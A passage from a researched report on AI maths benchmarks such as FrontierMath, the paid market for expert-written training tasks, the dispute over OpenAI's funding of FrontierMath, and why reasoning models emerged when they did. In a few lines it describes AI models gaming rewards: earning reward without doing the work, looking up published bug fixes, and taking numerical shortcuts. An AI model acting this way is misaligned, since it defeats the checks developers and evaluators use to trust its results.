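| 2025 | Experimental model (OpenAI) | 35 | Former medallists chosen by OpenAI |
| 2025 | DeepSeekMath-V2, four months later | 35 | DeepSeek's experts |
| 2026 | dots-note-3.0 (Xiaohongshu) | 42 | Olympiad organisers, according to the company |
| 2026 | Celia (Huawei) | 42 | Olympiad organisers, according to press reports |
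| 2026 | Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom and Moonshot AI | 42 each | AI agents, in an investor's private test |

In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports that companies received the problems after the students had finished and had to submit solutions by a deadline. Xiaohongshu said that the organisers graded its proofs and that nobody intervened during the test. Seven of the 666 students got full marks. The 2026 paper was probably no easier than the previous year's, since the gold threshold fell from 35 points to 29.

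The four other perfect scores came from Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures. Agents based on Anthropic's Claude graded these proofs, including those by Anthropic's own model, according to Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026). Automatic graders have improved since early 2025, when they gave failing proofs nearly half marks, but these scores are still weaker evidence than those from the organisers' graders. Huawei and Xiaohongshu have not published enough technical detail for outsiders to compare their systems' size, computing power or number of attempts, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026) reports.

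## What do AI companies pay experts to write, and why?

AI companies pay experts to write problems that their current models solve only some of the time, each with a checker or a scoring guide. Most public problems are now too easy for the strongest models to learn from. The companies first bought problems in mathematics and programming, and by 2026 they were also buying problems about office work. OpenAI has never said whether it bought any of o1's training problems.

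### Why the free problems ran short

In 2021 a group of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60% on OpenAI's primary-school word problems, and the company's best system scored 55%. By the end of 2024 its leading model scored 95% on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, according to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*. A model learns little from problems it solves this reliably, and even less from easier school problems.

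For an Epoch AI newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who build or buy training tasks. Several wanted a model to succeed on at least 2% to 3% of its attempts at a task, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. A model with a 2% success rate has a 73% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts, but only a 28% chance in 16. One person would discard a task once the success rate reached about 70%, so developers keep needing harder ones.

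### How an author makes a task

Accounts of the trade describe roughly the same stages.

1. A developer, or a company that recruits experts for it, asks for tasks in a particular field.
2. The author writes the task, an expected solution and the rule for marking answers.
3. The author or the company runs current models on the task. If they nearly always succeed, it is too easy.
4. If the models always fail, a second expert tries to solve the task without seeing the solution, because it may be impossible or have a wrong answer key.
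5. Reviewers look for ways to earn the reward without doing the work.

It has become difficult to write problems that models can't solve. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester, writes problems for Surge AI, which organized most of the writing of GSM8K. He comes up with problems he is convinced no model will solve for two years, then enters them into the latest ChatGPT and gets the answer in half an hour, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*.

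The last stage takes the most care when coding tasks are based on bugs in real projects. Barber and Denain's interviewees warn that a model may look up the published fix or find it in the project's later history. The tests can also be flawed, as OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified showed.

Programs can collect coding tasks from public projects, but most candidates are discarded. SWE-rebench started with 450,000 proposed changes on GitHub and ended with 21,336 tasks, fewer than 5%, according to *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026). Task sellers therefore also look for private code. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* reports that they spend large sums on companies' code archives, which record both bugs and their fixes.

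Mercor, which recruits experts, says it pays an average of $111 an hour and advertises $110 to $250 for doctors. The average for all AI training work is about $31 an hour. Mercor's chief executive says demand for experts is three to four times what the company can supply. But one founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts is fairly easy and the hard part is managing them and checking their work. Another interviewee worried about contractors who secretly use language models to write the tasks.

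In Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, one expert contractor complains that a client sharply cut the time allowed per task, withheld pay for work that ran over, and tripled the number of people competing for tasks.

### What a task costs

Many tasks now come with an RL environment, the software in which the model acts, such as a copy of a website or a spreadsheet program. Barber and Denain report these prices, though the website figure comes from SemiAnalysis, the research firm where Kourabi and Patel work.

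| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| Faithful copy of a complex program such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Contract with one seller | Often six or seven figures in dollars per quarter |
| Exclusive rights | Four to five times the ordinary price |

One researcher had seen contracts of $300,000 to $500,000, enough to buy 150 to 2,500 tasks at the usual prices. The 26,000 math problems from exams and contests that R1 trained on would have cost $5 million to $52 million at the same prices.

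The news site The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over a year. Barber and Denain cite this as a sign of rapid growth, though Anthropic may have spent more or less. They also point out that computing costs far more. One projection puts OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development at about $19 billion in 2026.

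### Mechanize's calculation

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argue that developers should pay much more per task. They work at Mechanize, which sells software engineering tasks to AI companies, and their essay ends with a job advertisement. Their argument starts from the cost of the computing that a single task uses up:

- A long task will soon take about 500,000 tokens per attempt. The estimate for August 2025 was 100,000, and they expected that to grow fivefold in a year.
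- xAI charged customers $15 per million tokens of output from its Grok 4 model, so an attempt costs $7.50.
- The model makes 64 attempts, which cost $480.
- The developer uses the task in five training runs, which brings the total to $2,400.

They argue that if a developer spends $2,400 on computing for a task, it makes little sense to save money by buying a poor task for $100. They predicted that within about a year developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task. Most of the prices Barber and Denain heard some months later were lower, though the highest came close.

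The total changes a lot with the assumptions. Each row of this table changes one of them and leaves the others as they were.

| Assumption | Computing cost per task |
|---|---|
| Mechanize's figures | $2,400 |
| 100,000 tokens per attempt, the 2025 estimate | $480 |
| 16 attempts | $600 |
| 128 attempts | $4,800 |
| $5 per million tokens | $800 |
| One training run | $480 |

Mechanize says R1's training used 64 attempts per problem, but DeepSeek reports 16 for R1-Zero. DeepSeek's earlier math model used 64. Still, Barber and Denain's interviewees suggest that hard tasks may need 64 or more attempts.

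The token price is also debatable. Erdil and colleagues use the price to customers because a company can't sell the computing it uses to train a model. This holds only if customers would have bought that computing. Otherwise the cost is what the company pays to run its chips, which is probably well below the selling price. At $5 per million tokens, five runs of 16 attempts, each using 100,000 tokens, would cost only $40 in total.

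Other estimates disagree too. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, put the computing cost of a hard software task at $10 to $1,000. A commenter thought this was 10 to 100 times too low and suggested about 10,000 attempts. However, that number comes from multiplying 100 training steps by 100 attempts per step, which describes a whole training run, and a run would normally cover many tasks.

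Even if the $2,400 figure is right, it doesn't determine what a task is worth. With $2,400 of computing, a $100 task costs $2,500 in all and a $2,400 task costs $4,800. The more expensive task is the better buy only if the model learns about 1.9 times as much from it, which Erdil and colleagues don't measure. The comparison of open math collections gives their view some support, since the small, clean DAPO-Math-17k did better than much larger sets. But its problems came from a public website, so careful selection and rewriting may help as much as paying a high price.

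### FrontierMath

The best-documented set of commissioned problems is FrontierMath, which Epoch AI announced in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians wrote original problems for it, because leading models already scored close to the maximum on GSM8K and MATH. The first 300 problems ranged from hard undergraduate work to early research, and no model solved more than 2% of them.

The problems are hard, but a program can mark them. The model submits a short Python function that must return the answer, often a whole number or a formula, within 30 seconds. A correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0. Authors therefore have to turn a piece of research into a question with a definite answer.

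Epoch AI's job advertisements offered $300 to $1,000 per problem, according to a comment on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Assuming about 1,000 problems, the commenter estimated that the whole FrontierMath set cost between $400,000 and $2 million. The true cost of 300 problems could be lower.

In 2025 Epoch AI added Tier 4, 50 problems meant to challenge professors in the relevant field. An author earned $7,500 for each problem that OpenAI's o4-mini could not solve. Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI* describes a weekend that May when 30 mathematicians met in Berkeley to write the last problems and found only 10 that the model could not solve. One of the mathematicians, Ken Ono, posed what he considered an open question in number theory, and o4-mini answered it in about ten minutes.

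#### The dispute over OpenAI's funding

Most contributors did not know that OpenAI was paying for the work. On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced its o3 model and said it had solved 25.2% of FrontierMath, when the previous best was 2.0%. Epoch AI acknowledged OpenAI's support in its paper the same day. In the January LessWrong post, a writer whom Fortune (2025) identifies as an Epoch AI contractor complained that contributors had signed confidentiality agreements without knowing who would see the problems.

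Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director and later a co-author of the Mechanize essay, apologized. He wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing the source of the money, and that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then gave a slightly different account, in which Epoch AI had needed permission to name OpenAI in public but could have told the problem writers that an AI company was the sponsor. So Epoch AI was at least partly responsible for what the writers didn't know.

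The statement also confirmed that OpenAI owned the 300 problems and could see the solutions to all but 50. Epoch AI was still preparing those 50, so it could not independently check o3's score when OpenAI announced it. OpenAI staff denied training on the problems or using them to guide the development of o1 or o3.

Some commenters on LessWrong thought the promise not to train on the problems missed the point. A developer that can run a hard test whenever it likes can compare many small models and keep the training methods that score best, without training on the test.

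Later scores give some evidence on whether OpenAI trained its models on the solutions. If it had, they should do better on the problems whose solutions it could see. On the first three tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of those problems and 42% of the others, but on Tier 4 it solved 25% of the first group and 55% of the second. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* notes that neither difference is statistically significant. The sets of problems are small, and the scores come from a later model than o3.

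#### Errors and saturation

Problems written by experts still contained errors. OpenAI found more than expected when it tested its models, and Epoch AI then had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 flag suspicious problems for mathematicians to review. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the corrected version of June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed 7, leaving 43. GSM8K's primary-school problems had an estimated serious error rate of 1.7%, but each takes a minute to check, while a FrontierMath problem can take an expert days.

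When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38%. On the version with corrected answer keys, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0% and GPT-6 Astra 97.6%, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). Epoch AI has published two of the 43 problems and scores models on the other 41, so Astra answered 40 correctly. The corrections probably raised scores a little, since a wrong key counts a right answer as a mistake. In September 2026 Astra solved the last Tier 4 problem that no model had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote that problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts but Astra's solution was close to his own.

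Models took 14 months to solve every problem in a set that experts had needed weeks of research to write. Epoch AI has since turned to problems with no known answer. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom ask models to prove or disprove 68 open conjectures in Lean, with a budget of $300 per problem. Astra resolved two, and the other four models resolved none.

### From mathematics to office work

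Demand for new math problems may be falling. Barber and Denain's interviewees say these problems are easy to produce, but training on them improves a model's other abilities less than expected. Coding remains in high demand, and one founder expected office tasks to "explode" in 2026. Such office tasks include filing an expense report, updating customer records and building a table from raw sales data.

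A program can easily mark some office tasks, for example by comparing a finished spreadsheet with a reference version. Others need a rubric. In ChinaTalk's example, a company wants its model to make better PowerPoint slides, so a seller might build a copy of PowerPoint and hire management consultants and designers to write the scoring criteria. The copied software can be poor, and one researcher complained to Barber and Denain about many useless, buggy copies of websites.

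Developers also need to test models on this kind of work. For its GDPval benchmark, OpenAI had experts with an average of 14 years' experience write more than 1,000 tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a tax return. Other experts compare a model's work with a professional's, without a fixed answer key. Kourabi and Patel report that GPT-5.2, the best model in January 2026, matched or beat the professional on about 71% of the tasks.

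### Did paid problems help train o1 and its successors?

OpenAI's short description of o1's training data mentions partnerships and in-house data sets, but doesn't say how many problems OpenAI bought, if any. Barber and Denain write that o1 trained on math and coding problems with checkable answers, but they don't say where the problems came from. FrontierMath almost certainly didn't contribute, because Epoch AI was still collecting problems for it when o1 came out in September 2024.

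OpenAI had already paid people to write the problems in GSM8K and to label solutions for PRM800K. It might have commissioned harder problems for o1 in the same way, but this is a guess based on its earlier practice.

The evidence is better for later systems, though most of it comes from industry analysts. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI bought hundreds of copied websites to develop ChatGPT Agent, which operates a web browser for its user. They also say the model behind OpenAI's 2025 olympiad result benefited from large amounts of math and code data, but not how much of that data OpenAI bought. They believe purchased environments did much to improve two Chinese models, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. ChinaTalk estimates that American companies sell roughly half a billion dollars' worth of data to Chinese laboratories, only part of it RL environments.

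AI companies still train on free material. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks taken from GitHub, according to Kourabi and Patel. They count more than 35 companies selling RL environments in January 2026, nearly all start-ups with fewer than 20 employees. Most of these sellers probably had little to offer when OpenAI was training o1, although the larger firms that recruit experts were already in business.

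## Was data, an idea or something else the last thing to arrive?

By 2022, more than two years before o1, researchers had published the main ideas and had a large stock of checkable problems. The last things to arrive were probably base models that could already solve many of the problems, and the decision to train those models with reinforcement learning for a long time. The evidence comes mostly from DeepSeek and academic groups, because OpenAI has not described what it tried before o1.

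### The argument for data

In a 2016 essay for the online magazine Edge, *Datasets Over Algorithms*, the physicist and computer scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross proposed that a shortage of data, more than of ideas, had delayed many famous advances in AI. To support this, he took six advances and counted how many years before each one researchers had published the key algorithm and the key dataset had become available.

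| Advance | Key algorithm and its age | Key dataset and its age |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level recognition of spontaneous speech, 1994 | Hidden Markov model, 10 years | Recordings of newspaper articles and other texts, 3 years |
| Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess, 1997 | NegaScout search, 14 years | 700,000 grandmaster games, 6 years |
| Google translates Arabic and Chinese, 2005 | Statistical translation, 17 years | 1.8 trillion tokens of web and news text, under 1 year |
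| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | Mixture of experts, 20 years | 8.6 million documents from Wikipedia and similar sites, 1 year |
| GoogLeNet classifies images almost as well as people, 2014 | Convolutional neural network, 25 years | ImageNet, 4 years |
| DeepMind matches people at 29 Atari games, 2015 | Q-learning, 23 years | Arcade Learning Environment, 2 years |
| Average | 18.2 years | 2.7 years |

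Wissner-Gross wrote that breakthroughs came on average about 18 years after the algorithm was proposed and less than 3 years after the dataset became available, which agrees with his figures. He suggested that the algorithms behind breakthroughs often already exist in old papers, and that deliberately building good datasets might speed up breakthroughs about tenfold. He thought researchers had neglected this work because funding and careers depended more on new algorithms.

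The AI researcher Jack Morris extended the argument to reasoning models in Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets* (2025). He lists four breakthroughs, each of which made a new source of data usable. Deep neural networks used ImageNet, and transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, used text from the web. Chatbot training used people's ratings of replies, and reasoning models used programs such as calculators and compilers, which can check a model's output. In his view, the underlying methods all existed by the 1990s.

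Morris also cites researchers who spent about a year adjusting a different architecture in hundreds of ways. It eventually performed about as well as a transformer trained on the same data, which he takes as a sign that a dataset limits what any model can learn from it. But the researchers already had the transformer's score as a target, so their result doesn't show how soon anyone would have found a good architecture without that target.

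His account of the history also gives ideas a larger part than his title does. He writes that transformers "unlocked" training on the web, so the idea came first and made the data useful. Compilers and automatic judges had likewise existed for decades before language models could write programs worth judging. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* also puts data first, but concedes that reinforcement learning may be the most efficient way to give a model a new ability such as reasoning. Other developers can then give their own models the ability by training them to imitate that model's output.

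### Data counted as algorithmic progress

Forecasters often divide AI progress into computing power and "algorithmic progress", which is whatever computing power doesn't explain, so better training data counts as algorithmic progress. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) acknowledges that its method can't show whether models need less data because the data improved or because algorithms use it better. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) still uses a single number for progress in algorithms and data.

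RLVR depends on collections of problems and on base models trained on mathematical text, so the arrival of reasoning models may not be due to a new algorithm alone. It is unclear how much of what is usually called "algorithmic progress" comes from data. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds only moderate differences between most datasets in the first stage of training, though it says newer ones could have a larger effect.

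### What the lags leave out

Wissner-Gross chose his six cases by hand, and all are successes. A fair test would also count datasets that led to nothing for years. Ape210K and APPS, for example, were available by 2021, but no reasoning model appeared until 2024.

He also dated algorithms and datasets differently. He counted each algorithm's age from its first publication, even though the successful system used a later variant. But he counted Watson's documents as one year old because IBM had updated them the year before, although Wikipedia had opened in 2001.

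Changing a few of these dates has a large effect on the averages. AlexNet, the network that made convolutional networks the standard for images, dates from 2012, two years before GoogLeNet. DeepMind published a neural-network version of Q-learning in 2013, two years before the Atari result in the table. Using those two dates lowers the average age of the algorithms from 18.2 years to 10.8. Dating Watson's documents from the opening of Wikipedia raises the average for datasets from 2.7 years to 4.2. The datasets are still newer, but the ratio between the two averages drops from nearly 7 to under 3.

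The comparison also has no column for computing power. Deep Blue used special chess chips, and AlexNet used graphics processors. If the chips for an advance became affordable only in a certain year, developers would probably have trained on the newest large dataset available then. The dataset would look recent even if a lack of data had not caused the delay.

### The same method applied to o1

The table applies the method to o1, counting back from its release in September 2024. The oldest idea in the table is REINFORCE, a rule for making actions more probable when they lead to a reward. STaR approximates a formula that applies this rule to chains of thought.

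| Item | Kind | Date | Years before o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | Idea | 1992 | 32 |
| Codeforces | Problems | 2010 | 14 |
| MATH | Problems | March 2021 | 3.5 |
| GSM8K | Problems | October 2021 | 2.9 |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Idea | January 2022 | 2.7 |
| STaR | Idea | March 2022 | 2.5 |

The answer depends on which idea and which problems are treated as key. REINFORCE was published 32 years before reasoning models arrived and GSM8K less than three years before, so with that pair, data seems to have been the bottleneck. Codeforces appeared 14 years before and STaR two and a half, so with that pair, the idea seems to have come last. MATH and chain-of-thought prompting appeared less than a year apart.

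Comparing average ages doesn't settle whether data or ideas arrived last. The mean age is 12.4 years for the three ideas and 6.8 for the three sets of problems, which suggests data came later. The median ages are 2.7 and 3.5 years, which suggests ideas did. Adding GRPO, from February 2024, would make an idea the latest arrival, and then adding NuminaMath, from July 2024, would make it data again. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether o1 used either.

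DeepSeek's experiments suggest that GRPO was convenient but not essential. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm from 2017, uses a second model to make estimates partway through a solution, and a setting controls how heavily it relies on them. On MATH problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with the usual setting, but came close to it when the setting was changed so that PPO used the final reward directly. PPO could therefore have achieved much of what GRPO did, although a team that kept the usual setting might have concluded that it could not.

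The problems were old too. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that all the math problems used to train R1 came from competitions held before 2023, at least 20 months before o1, though DeepSeek still had to collect and clean them. Neither the ideas nor the problems explain the two and a half years between STaR and o1.

### Did base models have to improve first?

Early in the project, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to two smaller base models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 16 billion, of which only some were active for each token. Neither improved meaningfully on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, which the company used to track progress. As their solutions grew longer, the models began to repeat themselves and could not use the extra length to reason better. Models with 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion parameters improved substantially.

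DeepSeek concluded that the method depends heavily on the capacity of the base model, but a later trial complicates this. The company trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematical model from Alibaba, for about 10,000 steps. The trained model scored 22.3% on the 2024 exam and 18.1% on the 2025 exam, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for Alibaba's version trained to answer questions. DeepSeek chose this base model because Alibaba released it in August 2024, so it could not have learned from o1's output.

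| Base model | Parameters | 2024 exam after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Math-7B | 7 billion | 22.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | 671 billion | 77.9% |

Size alone doesn't explain these differences. DeepSeek-V3-Base uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token, not many more than Qwen2.5-32B has, but the three models were trained on different text and probably on different problems. DeepSeek doesn't report how long its failed runs lasted or what text those small models were trained on, so either could help explain why Qwen2-Math-7B succeeded.

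In a wider comparison, *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train ten base models with the same settings, drawing problems only from the GSM8K and MATH training sets. Each model got roughly 8,000 problems of a difficulty that suited it. The table shows six of the models, with their average scores on six math tests and, separately, their averages over 32 attempts at the 2024 Invitational.

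| Base model | Released | Six tests, before and after | Invitational, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | September 2023 | 5.3% → 18.6% | 0.0% → 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | February 2024 | 11.3% → 29.2% | 0.0% → 0.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 10.6% → 22.0% | 0.2% → 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 40.3% → 55.2% | 0.3% → 15.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | September 2024 | 45.9% → 61.9% | 4.5% → 27.2% |
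| Mistral-Small-24B | January 2025 | 27.6% → 49.6% | 0.5% → 13.1% |

Every model gained at least 11 points on average, but the three weakest still solved almost none of the Invitational problems. Mistral-7B-v0.1, the oldest, gained mostly on GSM8K, where its score rose from 21.2% to 75.0%. Its longer solutions were gibberish in a mixture of languages. Llama-3.1-8B finished behind the older DeepSeek-Math-7B, which had trained on far more mathematical text for its size.

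Qwen2.5's lead could partly reflect test problems in its training text, because Alibaba released it months after the 2024 exam. The evidence so far makes that explanation less likely for Mistral-Small-24B. Before training, it almost never checked its work or went back to an earlier step, and afterwards it did so in about half of its solutions to olympiad-level problems. Its single attempts also became more accurate than the best of eight attempts had been before training. The 2021 problems could bring out the habits of a reasoning model in a capable enough base model.

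Better base models came partly from better data, so this evidence also supports a version of Wissner-Gross's argument. The better data included mathematical web text and possibly chatbot answers that people posted online. DeepSeek found many answers written by OpenAI's models in the web pages it used, and says its base model may have gained knowledge from them indirectly. Such pages were rare before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

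### Computing power and training software

The reinforcement learning was cheap for a large company. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 of Nvidia's H800 chips for about 198 hours. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, that cost $202,000. Producing the examples for R1 to imitate and training R1 brought the total to $294,000. These figures exclude the cost of the base model and the earlier experiments.

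Google, OpenAI and Meta could all have afforded several times as much computing power in 2022, even on slower chips. Computing power probably mattered more for the base models, which take far more of it to train. A university group in 2022 could not have afforded a base model of that size or the long training run that followed.

The software is a better candidate for something that arrived late. For each round of training, R1-Zero wrote 8,192 solutions. Towards the end each could run to 65,536 tokens, so a single round could produce up to 537 million tokens. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a system with four parts that made this practical:

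1. Many copies of the model write solutions at the same time, using vLLM, a fast open-source program for running language models that dates from 2023.
2. The system scores the solutions with whatever models the training needs, such as the reference copy that GRPO uses.
3. Checkers run the code and match the answers. This is slow, so the system does it while other parts are working.
4. The training program updates the model, after packing solutions of different lengths together so that little computing goes to waste.

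After each stage that uses a model, the system moves the model out of the chips' memory to make room for the next. The engineering also draws on other recent work that makes long solutions faster to generate. Morris lists a 2022 method for using chip memory faster and a 2023 method for writing text more quickly. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), new algorithms often have to be fitted to existing hardware and software before they work at scale.

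But this doesn't show that the software had to come before reasoning models. A large company can write its own tools, and by 2019 OpenAI had used large-scale reinforcement learning to train a system to play the computer game *Dota 2*. Better public software does more to explain why so many groups could repeat DeepSeek's work in 2025.

### The decision to run for longer

Six months before o1, *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (Havrilla, Du and colleagues, 2024) tested most of the ingredients together. The team, led from Meta, trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on GSM8K. One version used PPO with a reward for correct final answers. In another, called expert iteration, the model wrote 96 solutions to each question and was then trained on its own correct ones, much as in STaR.

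| Training | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of written solutions | 41% | 48% |
| The same, then PPO with right-or-wrong rewards | 44% | 51% |
| Expert iteration | 48% | 53% |

The gains were small and soon stopped. Expert iteration reached its best score after two rounds. During training, the share of problems that a model solved at least once in 96 attempts also levelled off early. Havrilla and colleagues concluded that the models hardly explored beyond the kinds of solution they had already learned by imitation. They also found that scores stopped rising after about a million attempts, so a manager reading these results in March 2024 would have had little reason to run five million attempts.

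Part of the problem may have been the imitation stage. Zeng and colleagues found that training a model on ordinary worked solutions first raised its score quickly but left it with a lower score after reinforcement learning, because it explored less. DeepSeek left that stage out of R1-Zero for a similar reason. Leaving it out was an idea, but not a new one, since STaR had done without it in 2022. It was also not enough for Havrilla and colleagues, whose models trained without written solutions finished within 10 points of the others and did not become reasoning models.

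Some of R1-Zero's most distinctive behaviour appeared late. The word "wait", a sign that the model was reconsidering a step, was nearly absent early in training. It appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000 and became much more common after step 8,000. At about step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the length limit on solutions, and both length and scores jumped. A team that stopped after 4,000 steps would have seen scores improve but little of this behaviour. Small trials can also mislead because some new methods have stronger effects in larger training runs, as the *International AI Safety Report* notes.

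DeepSeek reduced the risk by working in stages. It first tried the method on a model with about 30 billion parameters, using older chips, and the promising results gave it the confidence to train the full-sized model. Once o1 was public, DeepSeek also knew that OpenAI had succeeded. OpenAI had no such example to follow, so the decision to commit to long training runs is a plausible last step for o1. The evidence is indirect, because OpenAI has not said when it first tried long runs or what persuaded it to continue.

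### Experiments that could separate the causes

Researchers could train a base model from 2021 with the method and problems of 2025. GPT-J, STaR's starting model, would be an easy choice, but it would probably fail because it solved too few GSM8K problems to learn much from them. It can also handle only 2,048 tokens at a time, while R1 averaged 8,793 tokens of reasoning on contest problems from 2024. Researchers would have to extend GPT-J's limit first, or a failure would show only that the limit was too low.

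A fairer test would use a large old model. GPT-3 is not public, but in 2022 Meta gave researchers access to OPT-175B, which is the same size. If modern training turned OPT-175B into a reasoning model, that would show that better base models were not necessary and that the delay came from method, software or spending. If the training failed, researchers would need to repeat it on a newer model of similar size. Success with the newer model would show that the base model made the difference. The trials with Mistral-7B-v0.1 suggest that this result is more likely.

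Researchers could test whether newer problem collections were needed by giving a modern base model a long training run on the 2021 problems alone. Zeng and colleagues did a short version of this with Qwen2.5-32B, which reached 27.2% on the 2024 Invitational. DeepSeek trained the same base model for over 10,000 steps on problems in math, code and science, and it reached 47.0%. The 20-point gap could come from the extra problems, the longer run or both. If a long run on the old problems also reached about 47%, the newer collections were not needed for that score. Models trained only on MATH stopped improving in the earlier experiment, which suggests that the long run would fall short.

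A further experiment would measure how much of the improvement in base models came from data. Researchers would use the same amount of computing to train four base models, one for each combination of text from 2022 or 2025 with architecture and training methods from 2022 or 2025. They would then put all four through the same reinforcement learning. This step is needed because, in the experiments with Llama models and mathematical web text, models with similar scores could respond very differently to rewards.

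Such experiments could show what was technically possible in 2022, but not why no company did it then, which depends on what each company believed and had already tried.
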